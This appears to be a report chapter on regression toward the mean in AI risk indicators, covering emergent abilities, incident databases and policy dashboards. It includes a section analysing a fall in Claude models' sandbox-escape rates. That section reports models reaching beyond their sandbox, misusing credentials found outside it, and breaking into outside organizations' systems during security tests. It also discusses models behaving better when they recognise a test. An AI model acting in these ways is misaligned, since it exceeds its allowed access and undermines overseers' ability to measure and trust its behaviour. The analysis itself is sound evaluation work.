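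Later work showed that this explanation accounts for some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain threshold, and then improved, even with metrics that give partial credit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

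Calling these jumps a mirage also has a practical problem, because in many cases only complete success counts. An attack on a computer system that gets nine of ten steps right may achieve nothing, so a rise in the rate of complete success from 11 to 60 percent would be a real increase in danger even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. A metric that gives partial credit is better for anticipating the change, though an all-or-nothing metric may be closer to the harm.

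Neither side of the dispute gives a committee reason to expect the score to fall back. Larger models do get more answers completely right, and will continue to. Steep rises on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and in the length of tasks that models can complete have also continued. A committee could still mistake the steepest part of the curve for a sudden change in the rate of progress. A second metric that gives partial credit, calculated from the same answers, will usually show whether such a change occurred.

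### A fall from 39 percent to 3 percent

When a frightening safety score improves soon after people start watching it, regression toward the mean is an obvious possible explanation. One such score measures how often an AI system uses credentials or files from outside its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks the system can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios when tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The rate was 3.3 percent for the later Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

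The circumstances fit the pattern of an indicator chosen after a shock. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four such cases. On September 1, Anthropic published Mythos 5.1 with a safety document, the *System Card* (2026), whose contents list has no section on sandbox escapes. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for Mythos 5.2 has one.

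#### Could it be noise?

Chance can't account for a fall of 36 points, from 39 to 3.3 percent. Even with only 30 scenarios per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 9.5 points, and the fall is almost four times that. The actual test was probably much larger. Anthropic has since described a sandbox evaluation called Siren, which has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 flawed sandboxes, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). With 1,700 scenarios, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

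Scenarios that share a sandbox may not be independent, since a model that finds the hole once may find it every time. Even if the test amounted to only 26 independent trials, the fall would still be about three and a half standard errors.

Selection adds little to this. Suppose people noticed Mythos 5 because it had the worst reading among ten equally risky models, each tested on 1,700 independent scenarios. The expected overstatement would be less than two percentage points. It may well be zero, because real incidents had already drawn attention to the model, and the luck that made those incidents happen doesn't bias a new test. The drop from 3.3 to 3.1 percent is only about a third of a standard error, even with 1,700 scenarios, so it is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5.

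A large sample would not protect against bias in how the scenarios were selected. If the designers had kept scenarios because Mythos 5 misbehaved in them, the test would exaggerate how often that model misbehaves compared with later ones. Running the old and new models on freshly written scenarios would show whether this had happened.

#### What the rate counts

In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), each scenario gives a model a routine task and places something outside the sandbox that would help to finish it. 杨 reports that Siren separately measures whether the model reaches outside the sandbox or tries to, whether it uses what is there, and whether it does so without reasonable authorization. On the last and most serious measure, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 25.8 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude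 5.5 models in between 0.6 and 1.6 percent. The 39 percent figure is probably higher than 25.8 because it includes uses that the model had some reason to think were allowed.

The newer models look much less reassuring on the mildest measure. They still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. Misuse of things found outside has nearly disappeared, but a reader could easily take the headline *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) to mean that the models now stay inside. A dashboard with a single line called "sandbox escapes" could put the same model at 1 percent or at 30, depending on the measure used.

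#### Retraining, different models and test awareness

Retraining is a plausible cause of the fall. 杨 reports that Anthropic isn't certain why the newer models do better, but its researchers think that training on examples and simulated tasks that involve respecting boundaries may have helped. The 12.7 percent reading for Mythos 5.1 supports a real change, since it lies between the two extremes and comes from the same line of models. In a separate automated audit reported in its system card, Mythos 5.1 was also less prone to misaligned behavior overall than Mythos 5.

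Part of the apparent trend comes from comparing different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as an upgrade of Opus 5, so the drop from 39 to 3.3 percent compares two lines of models and doesn't show how much either one improved. The Mythos series is a fairer comparison, and it still falls steeply, from 25.8 to 12.7 to at most 1.6 percent.

Instructions also have a large effect. According to 杨, telling a model what kind of sandbox it was in, what was off limits and when to stop and report reduced attempts to reach outside it by 68 to 96 percent. With those instructions and two other safeguards, even Mythos 5 misbehaved in only 0.1 percent of scenarios. A change in the standard instructions could therefore reduce misbehavior by as much as the difference between models, so testers have to hold the instructions fixed before they credit the model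 with the improvement.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that newer models behave better because they recognize the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card, based on an automated audit that examined the models' internal states. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction.

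As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.2 recognized 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, but was otherwise no better than Mythos 5. Its rate would be 57 percent of Mythos 5's 39 percent, or about 22 percent, instead of 3.1 percent. For awareness to explain the whole fall, the model would have to recognize the test and behave well because of it in about 92 percent of scenarios. That is possible, because sandbox scenarios may be easier to recognize than the ones in the audit.

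However, the comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 counts against this explanation. Their awareness rates in the audit were nearly identical, at 35 and 36 percent, but Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources in 12.7 percent of Siren scenarios and Opus 5.5 in at most 1.6 percent. Something other than awareness probably explains the difference, unless Opus 5.5 is much better at recognizing this particular test. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, found a marked increase in stated awareness of being tested but only modest effects on behavior.

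The fall therefore almost certainly reflects a real change in how the models behave in this test, and better training is the most likely main cause. It is less clear how far the change carries over to ordinary use. More scenarios of the same kind would reduce the already small standard error, but they would not show whether the models behave differently when they detect no signs of a test.

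## Incident databases: what a spike in reports shows

An incident count depends on what went wrong, who noticed, which stories journalists wrote, and what the people running the database were looking for that month, whereas a benchmark score comes from a fixed list of tasks. The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. If incidents happened independently at a steady rate, two such years would typically differ by only about 24, so chance can't explain the difference of 129.

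Noise is therefore a minor problem for the annual total but a major one for a single category's monthly count, where people usually find spikes.

### How the two main databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, and that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some run keyword searches. Human editors then group reports of the same event under one number and decide whether it fits the definition of an incident. The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. Because those 123 people sent 84 percent of submissions, the monthly count can change when one of them takes up a new topic or stops submitting for a while.

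The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and mostly automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, where AI led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could lead to harm; and unrelated news. Another model compares each new entry with similar earlier ones and merges those that seem to match. By spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

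Many hazards are events in which nothing went wrong. In early December 2026, the OECD monitor's public page, *AIM*, listed a warning from the head of MI6 and Tesla's goal of worldwide autonomous driving by 2027 as hazards. Five of the 18 newest entries concerned fears that AI would break encryption, and two of those five described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. One big story can therefore produce a small spike in two days.

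Long-running stories also produce multiple entries. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. If a death linked to a chatbot leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement, it may appear four times.

The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing an older machine-learning classifier with language models. It has been reclassifying earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 will combine counts made by two methods, much as the Prussian suicide statistics did after the national civil service took over the records.

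### From a fraud to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a harm must pass through before it appears in a database. Suppose a retired man sends $5,000 to a caller who sounds like his daughter.

1. Detection: he has to find out that the caller wasn't his daughter.
2. Attribution: he or the police have to realize that software cloned her voice, instead of assuming that the caller was a good mimic.
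3. Recording: someone has to write the case down, and the record has to survive.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record has to reach someone who will publicize it, such as a local reporter.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the article.
6. Scope: the case has to fit the database's definition.

The losses multiply, so if half of the cases pass each filter, 6,400 frauds produce 100 entries. If voice cloning then becomes a fashionable subject and three-quarters of the recorded cases reach the press instead of half, the same 6,400 frauds will produce 150 entries, and the committee will see a 50 percent rise in entries.

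Incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who can complain publicly. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. Databases also overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

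A constant bias would barely distort a trend, because it would affect every month equally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that the biases in the AI Incident Database are changing in opposite directions. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual incidents become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much larger, according to the paper. If so, rising counts understate the growth in harm, and a later fall may reflect only a decline in journalists' interest.

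### Harm, use and attention in one number

A 55 percent rise in reports could come entirely from 25 percent more use and a 24 percent greater chance that a harm gets reported, since 1.25 × 1.24 = 1.55. The total alone isn't enough to separate these causes, but Mengesha and colleagues tried to do so for one harm, conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. In their figures for the United States, the answer depends on what people count.

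| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Distinct individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
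| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.6 times |

Most of the 77 OECD entries were duplicates or general articles about chatbots and suicide. The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but some of its entries covered large numbers of people. Two of them raised the estimated number of harms recorded there from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

The last three rows are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult conversations to all self-harm conversations on all chatbots. Their uncertainty model gives only a 59 percent probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell. Even so, a tenfold rise in entries is clearly a poor guide to how much this harm grew, and the number of people affected may well have grown while each conversation became safer.

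### A chance spike among fourteen categories

Suppose a database sorts its incidents into 14 categories, each averaging five incidents a month, and the underlying rates never change. If incidents occur independently, each monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of random events in a fixed period. Its variance equals its mean, so each category's monthly count has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2.

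A given category has about a 7 percent chance of reaching a count of nine or more in a month. With 14 categories, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.932¹⁴, or about 63 percent. The highest of the 14 counts averages 9.1. A committee that looks for the fastest-growing category will therefore usually find one that appears to have risen about 80 percent above its normal level. That category's expected count for the next month is still five, and its actual count will be lower than this month's about nine times out of ten.

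These numbers are realistic for the AI Incident Database. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and its editor sorted them into ten groups. The average group therefore gained just under five incidents a month.

Real incidents also come in clusters, which makes chance spikes bigger. In the deepfake data that Abraham and colleagues studied, the variance was 1.85 times what a Poisson model predicts. With that much clustering, the highest count among the 14 categories would average about 11. A committee that reviews a whole year has 168 monthly counts to choose from, and even without clustering, the highest of those will reach 12 more often than not.

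### The Kosovo cluster

Editors can cause spikes too. One developed after reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton, who compiles the database's roundups, to look more closely at the local press and then work backward in time. The search turned up incidents that had received little or no attention abroad (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

Of the 148 new incidents, 15 concern Kosovo, and 14 of those are in the group for political influence operations. One editor's search therefore more than doubled that group, from 11 incidents to 25. A chart of incidents by the date they entered the database would show a wave of political manipulation in the summer of 2026.

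The events happened over a longer period. Five of the 14 date from August to December 2025, and the other nine from the weeks before the snap election of June 7, 2026. Some of the clustering is real, because elections attract fake videos. But if Atherton turns to another country next quarter, the group will probably shrink, and a committee could easily credit the fall to any election rules or platform policies introduced in the meantime.

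Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search was still worth doing because it preserved cases that the international press had missed, but it also made the trend harder to interpret.

### Self-driving cars: press reports and collision reports

Researchers usually have no full record of the harm against which to check a press-based count. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies testing them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They must also report how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

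The reported overlap is 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although those dates span only 74. The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123. Allowing for slow reporting raised it to at most 0.199, with the database lagging the state's records by two months, and chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

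Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months in each series separately into six phases, from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to a stable level under control. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.062.

Kappa was bound to be low here. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so all of those months went into the first phase. The state's series never entered that phase, because California had collisions every month. The two series could therefore agree in only 39 months. They agreed in 13 of those, against about eight expected by chance, which is still poor but a little better than a kappa of 0.062 suggests.

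Small monthly counts also explain part of the weak correlation. From 2014 to 2025, the database averaged 0.62 self-driving incidents a month, with a variance of 0.75. Chance alone would give a variance of about 0.62, which leaves 0.13 for real changes. The reliability of the monthly count is therefore 0.13/0.75, or about 0.17. Even if the real rate of newsworthy incidents followed collisions exactly, the correlation could hardly exceed √0.17, or about 0.4.

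The series also cover different events. The database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising, while the state's figures include minor bumps that newspapers wouldn't report. The comparison shows that a month's press-based count gives almost no information about that month's collisions. The comparison is weaker evidence about counts over longer periods, in which more of the noise would average out.

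Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the average number of self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following six months. That rise could easily have been chance, but a committee watching only the press-based count would have had no sign that a large source of collisions had disappeared.

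Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, California had 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat and the rate per mile drifted downward. They took this as a sign that wider deployment was causing the incidents. The decline in the rate wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also consistent with a constant rate.

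They conclude that people who know the industry, rather than an algorithm, should interpret the incidents. As an example, they read the California reports and identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as the points where risk changed. Their reading is sensible, but they already knew what had happened. A panel that had not seen the collision records would be a better test.

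### Did the industry bring the counts down?

Abraham and colleagues report that self-driving incidents jumped after two deaths, one involving a Tesla in 2016 and the other an Uber test car in 2018. Each time, incidents returned to their baseline within 6 to 12 months. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to the industry's responsiveness, since regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity can all hurt a company that runs an identifiable fleet.

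The counts would have come back down even without action by regulators. The paper's own forecasting model implies that about 95 percent of an unexpected rise disappears by the next month. When the count reached four in February 2025, the model forecast 0.8 for March. Similarly, Connecticut's road deaths would probably have fallen somewhat after 1955 without a crackdown on speeding.

The paper's phase labels make the cycles look more dramatic. A month counts as "rapid expansion" if the three-month trend rises by more than a small amount, whatever the level. One incident after two empty months is enough, and 57 percent of months have no incidents. The next empty month goes back to "no evidenced occurrence". The chart of the cycles shows the mix of phases over the previous 12 months, so a one-month burst stays visible for a year.

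A more direct test in the paper does not support the responsiveness theory. Abraham and colleagues compared incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. None of the differences was statistically significant. They had expected nine of the events to increase incidents and eight to reduce them, but only six of the 17 changes went in the expected direction. On average, there were fewer incidents after the Uber death than before it.

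Abraham and colleagues answer that companies respond so quickly that the six months after a crash include both the shock and the recovery. Uber, for example, suspended testing within nine days. But this explanation would fit any result, because they could attribute a rise to the shock and a fall to the response. The Cruise suspension, which comes from the mandatory reports, is much better evidence that the industry can reduce risk. The return of the press-based count to its usual level adds almost no evidence.

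### The deepfake count that stayed up

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, showed a different pattern. Abraham and colleagues analyzed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No agency records how many deepfakes people make, so the team estimated exposure from the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also adjusted for public attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". Then they looked for lasting breaks in the variation that neither factor explained.

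The adjusted series shifted upward in March 2022 and stayed up until the data ended 43 months later. The raw counts show the change just as clearly, rising from about one deepfake incident every four months before the break to 6.5 a month after it. Noise doesn't produce a 43-month run at that level. A committee that expected the count to regress toward its 2017–2021 average would have been wrong for more than three years.

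The exact date of the break and the height of the adjusted series are less certain. When Abraham and colleagues varied how fast old tools lose their importance, the break moved to between September 2021 and February 2022. When they allowed more breaks, the last eight months formed a separate period. The database recorded a record 13.2 incidents a month in that period, but the adjusted series fell almost to its long-run average because the popularity of the tools had grown even faster. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfake risk had really eased relative to the number of tools. GitHub stars are a weak measure of what fraudsters do, so the raw count is better evidence here that the problem had lasted.

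Press attention can also last. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran a story on fraud at "industrial scale", with a headline that called the post a study. In its next roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledged that the prominence of deepfake scams in the press affects which incidents it records. Press stories lead to new incident entries, the entries support a blog post, and the post leads to more press stories. This loop could keep a count high for years, though it is unlikely to have caused all of a more than twentyfold rise.

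Even if the shift is real, forecasts of the count can differ widely. Abraham and colleagues fitted three standard forecasting models to the same deepfake data. The model that pulls the series back toward its long-run average predicted 2.6 incidents a month over the following year, the one that extends the recent trend predicted 16.4, and the third predicted 8.8.

### Themes that come and go

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes are increasing, some are declining and some come and go. A committee is most likely to be misled by the themes that come and go, because if it adopts one as an indicator during a burst of coverage, reports will probably fall afterward whatever the committee does.

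All three patterns describe a theme's share of coverage, not its number of reports. If a theme goes from 20 reports out of 100 to 30 out of 200, its share falls from 20 to 15 percent even though its reports rise by half. A "declining" theme may therefore involve more harm than before.

Counts by category have moved in different directions too. TIME found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harmful interactions with chatbots rose. Reports of malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, were eight times as common as in 2022. In an earlier analysis, the AI Incident Database found that coverage of robot incidents dropped sharply after 2018 while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing, and suggested that journalists had shifted their focus. A similar shift could explain the 2025 fall in misinformation reports.

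### After the high of January 2026

The OECD monitor added about 330 entries a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, which passes on a Statista chart of the monitor's data, gives a figure of nearly 500 for January 2026, up from just over 200 in early 2024. The article describes these as incidents related to AI content, but the January figure is so far above the 2025 monthly average for all entries that it may well include every kind of incident.

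The monitor's running total suggests that there was no lasting fall in reports after January, although January looks like the sort of peak that should be followed by one. The total rose from 14,530 in spring 2026 to about 19,660 in early December. Over the five to eight months between those counts, that is 650 to 1,000 entries a month, at least double the 2025 average. The OECD's description of its method gives a daily average of about 10 entries in one place and 30 in another. If the second figure is more recent, it fits the same rise.

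A running total can't show whether the monthly count in February or March fell below January's, and some of the new entries may be old events that the OECD added while re-sorting its archive. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That is only mildly reassuring, because the share drops whenever newspapers print more about AI companies' products and stock prices.

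The AI Incident Database has also grown faster. It added 148 entries between May and July 2026, or 49 a month, compared with 30 a month in 2025. Without the Kosovo cases, the rate is still 44 a month. Some of the new entries cover events from as far back as 2020, so the total doesn't show how many incidents happened in those three months.

Sorting incidents by the date they happened avoids that problem but makes the newest months look low, because many of their incidents haven't reached the database yet. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. Deepfake reports usually arrive much sooner, but Abraham and colleagues still had to multiply the latest month's count by as much as five to make up for late reports. A committee that looks at such a chart soon after a peak will see a fall even if the real number of incidents is still rising.

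## Policy dashboards: adding indicators after a spike and crediting policies for the fall

If the people in charge of a dashboard add a benchmark score or incident count because it has just jumped, its later readings will tend to look like progress. Any policy they adopted in the meantime will tend to get the credit.

### How measures get onto three dashboards

The *AI Index Report 2026* is the latest edition of an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its chapter on responsible AI lists qualities to track, such as fairness, privacy and security. This edition adds several, including environmental sustainability and people's ability to challenge an AI system's decisions. The list cites official documents for each entry, such as the OECD's AI principles, but gives no rule for adding or dropping entries.

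Stanford HAI says it keeps the AI Incident Database as its main source of incident counts because the database is reliable and its records are stable. That is a good reason because it doesn't depend on the latest count.

The same chapter's chart of the OECD monitor's monthly incidents ends in January 2026 at a peak of 435, when the six-month average was 326. If the count merely returned to that average, someone who had started watching at the peak would see a 25 percent fall. The monitor's total grew even faster later in 2026, but nobody could have known that from the chart.

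Comparisons between years can also mislead when the companies, models or questions change. The average score on an index of AI companies' transparency rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI concludes that companies became less transparent. Chance is unlikely to move an average over several companies by 18 points, but a change in the companies or the questions could. On a test of how often models introduce false information into summaries, the top models had rates of 1.3 to 2.9 percent one year and 1.8 to 5.4 percent the next, but Stanford HAI warns that the two lists covered different models.

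The UK AI Security Institute at first shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* links the decision to publish to "an extraordinary pace of development" in those tests. So the institute launched its whole public dashboard after seeing striking results.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents a selection of the institute's findings, and some of its charts plot the best score so far. That line can only rise or stay level, so it can't show later scores falling back after a lucky record. If 30 equally capable models took a test and each score had an independent standard error of three points, the line would still climb by about six points. The gains in the charts are much larger than this effect could produce. Models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over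 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent by late 2025. On tests of self-replication, the ability to make working copies of themselves on other computers, success rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

The clearest example of a measure that first appeared with a striking number comes from employment statistics. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly table of the reasons companies give for job cuts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Job Cuts From AI Are Just Beginning, Challenger Report Suggests* (2023), the May 2023 table was apparently the first to list AI as a reason, for about 3,900 job cuts. A CNN story reproduced in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023) confirms this.

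Those jobs were less than 5 percent of the more than 80,000 that companies cut that month. But in *The A.I. job culling has already begun and 4,000 people lost work*, Shin (2023) treated the figure as a sign that a long-feared threat had arrived. AI may have cost people jobs before May 2023, but those cuts would have appeared in the table under other reasons, such as restructuring. The first figure in the new row was the one that had prompted its addition, so there was no earlier average to compare the next figure with.

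The row also depends on what employers choose to disclose. A year later, Andrew Challenger, a senior vice president at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, complained that employers were citing vague reasons for cuts that AI had partly caused (CME Group, 2024). If naming AI becomes fashionable, the count will rise even if AI eliminates no more jobs than before.

None of these cases proves that anyone chose an indicator just because it had the biggest recent rise. But without a written rule for choosing indicators, outsiders can't tell whether a dashboard's managers picked a measure for its importance or for its latest reading, so they can't tell how much of a later fall to attribute to regression toward the mean.

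### Vivid examples and the flight instructors

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman called this availability in their 1974 psychology paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*. Someone might estimate the risk of a heart attack by recalling acquaintances who have had one. A committee that has just watched a news report about a cloned voice may put voice fraud on its dashboard for the same reason, before anyone has counted the cases.

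People also tend to make predictions as extreme as the evidence they are given. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, subjects read accounts of a student teacher's performance in a single practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The two sets of judgments were identical, although one lesson is a poor predictor of performance five years later. A committee makes the same mistake when it assumes that next quarter's fraud count will be as high as this quarter's record.

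A famous example of the regression fallacy comes from the Israeli Air Force in the mid-1960s, when Kahneman told flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. A veteran instructor objected that when he praised cadets for a well-flown maneuver, they generally did worse on the next try. *Mean and Regressive* (Farrell, 2010) retells this story from a book by Justin Fox. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, the instructors had also noticed that cadets usually improved after harsh criticism of a rough landing, and they concluded that criticism helps and praise does harm.

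The cadets would have shown the same pattern if the instructors had said nothing, because unusually good and unusually bad landings are both partly luck. Tversky and Kahneman observe that because people tend to praise good performances and punish bad ones, they are "most often rewarded for punishing others and most often punished for rewarding them". The instructors might still have been right that criticism helps, but their experience couldn't show it because they had no comparable bad landings that they hadn't commented on.

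A regulator could learn the same false lesson. Suppose it praises the AI company with the best safety score each quarter and reprimands the one with the worst. If half of the variation in scores is noise, both companies' scores will on average move halfway back to the mean by the next quarter. The regulator will conclude that reprimands work and that praise makes companies careless.

### The blog post that became a study

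In the AI Incident Database's post about deepfake fraud as a "default business model", dated February 2, 2026, Atherton rounded up the 108 incidents the database had added since the start of November. Atherton calls the post a snapshot, and it has no estimate of how many frauds took place and no count from an earlier period for comparison.

Many of the entries were not recent. The post cites 18 impersonation scams as examples, including fake investment endorsements and fake doctors, but by its own dates only nine happened between November and January. One is from October 2023.

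After *The Guardian* called the post a study, other outlets did too. By February 9, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) had reported that deepfake fraud had "gone industrial", according to "a study by the AI Incident Database". The article also dated several serious cases involving schools and minors to November 2025 through January 2026, but that was when an editor had entered the cases. Atherton's post names seven school cases. Only one of them, in the Mexican state of Zacatecas, happened in those months, and the oldest goes back to October 2024.

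The post is not evidence of a recent surge, although the claim about fraud may well be true. TechCentral.ie also cites an estimate that British consumers lost £9.4 billion to AI fraud in the first nine months of 2025, and the long-run count of deepfake incidents had been high for years. A committee that already followed the AI Incident Database might have mistaken the "study" for independent confirmation, although it came from the same entries.

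The OECD's automated monitor can even count a report about a trend as another incident. OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023) is an entry about a report by the identity-checking company Onfido that found a 31-fold increase in deepfake fraud. OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Deepfake Scams* (2025) covers a scam-call study by Hiya, a company that sells call protection. The monitor classed both entries as real harm because the articles described actual losses, so each announcement of a surge slightly raised the monitor's own count.

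### A dashboard that improves by itself

A dashboard that keeps adding whichever measure recently rose most will show improvement even if nothing improves. Suppose the committee's forty measures all stay at a real level of 100. At the end of each quarter, the committee picks the measure whose reading rose most and adds it to a public dashboard. It never removes any.

Each new measure enters at about 115, by the best-of-forty calculation, while the measures already on the dashboard have returned to 100 on average. The average reading across k measures, including the new one, is therefore about 100 + 15/k.

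| Quarter | Measures on the dashboard | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 115 |
| 2 | 2 | 107.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 103.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 101.9 |

The average falls by 13 points in two years, and it falls fastest at the beginning, when the committee is most eager to show results. About six of the seven older measures will be lower than when the committee added them. If the committee wrote to the relevant companies each time it added a measure, the letters will seem to have worked in about six of the seven cases.

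The same process can hide real growth. Suppose every risk rises by five points a quarter. Each new measure still enters about 15 points above its real level, so the real level takes three quarters to reach the entry reading. By then the risk has risen by 15 points, but a chart that starts when the measure was added will show no change on average.

Real committees don't choose indicators solely because they spiked, and regression toward the mean is smaller for reliable measures. It is also easier to spot when the dashboard shows several years of history for each measure, because readers can see the usual level before the spike.

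### What Connecticut's neighbors add

Governor Ribicoff claimed to have saved forty lives in 1956 because road deaths fell from a record 324 to 284. If deaths occurred independently at a constant rate, two yearly totals of that size would typically differ by about 25, so a difference of 40 isn't very unusual. One crash can kill several people, so the random variation was probably larger.

The apparent benefit also varied widely during the year. Campbell and Ross report that deaths were down by ten after three months, which Ribicoff called "positive proof" that people were driving more slowly and better. Deaths were down by 22 at the end of June, but by the beginning of September, after a bad summer, they were down by only one, 194 against 195. Officials then switched to other comparisons, pointing out that deaths had risen 7 percent nationally, that people in Connecticut were driving more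 miles, and that fatal accidents were a smaller share of all accidents. These points might have been fair, but officials chose them after the original measure had stopped showing success.

The state did crack down on speeding. Ribicoff appointed the local judges and threatened not to reappoint those who were lenient. License suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956, and speeding arrests fell from 4,377 to 2,735. Campbell and Ross think fewer drivers probably broke the speed limit, though police may also have started to overlook minor offenses because the penalty was so severe.

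They compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island to see what might have happened without the crackdown. Deaths per head fell in all five states in 1956. In Rhode Island, which had no crackdown, deaths per head rose in 1955 much as they did in Connecticut, then fell even more in 1956. This is strong evidence against crediting the first year's drop to the policy.

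The following years suggest that Connecticut's strictness did reduce deaths. Rhode Island's death rate climbed in 1957, 1958 and 1959, while Connecticut's kept falling and moved further below the average of its neighbors. Regression can explain a drop after a peak, but it isn't a plausible explanation for a gap that widened for three more years. The comparison could understate the benefit if Connecticut's strictness also made drivers slow down in neighboring states.

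In a companion article, *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, Glass examined the deaths month by month. December 1955, when Ribicoff acted, had the highest death rate per mile in the five years before the crackdown. Deaths dropped sharply in January, but they fell from December to January in six of the eight winters in the data.

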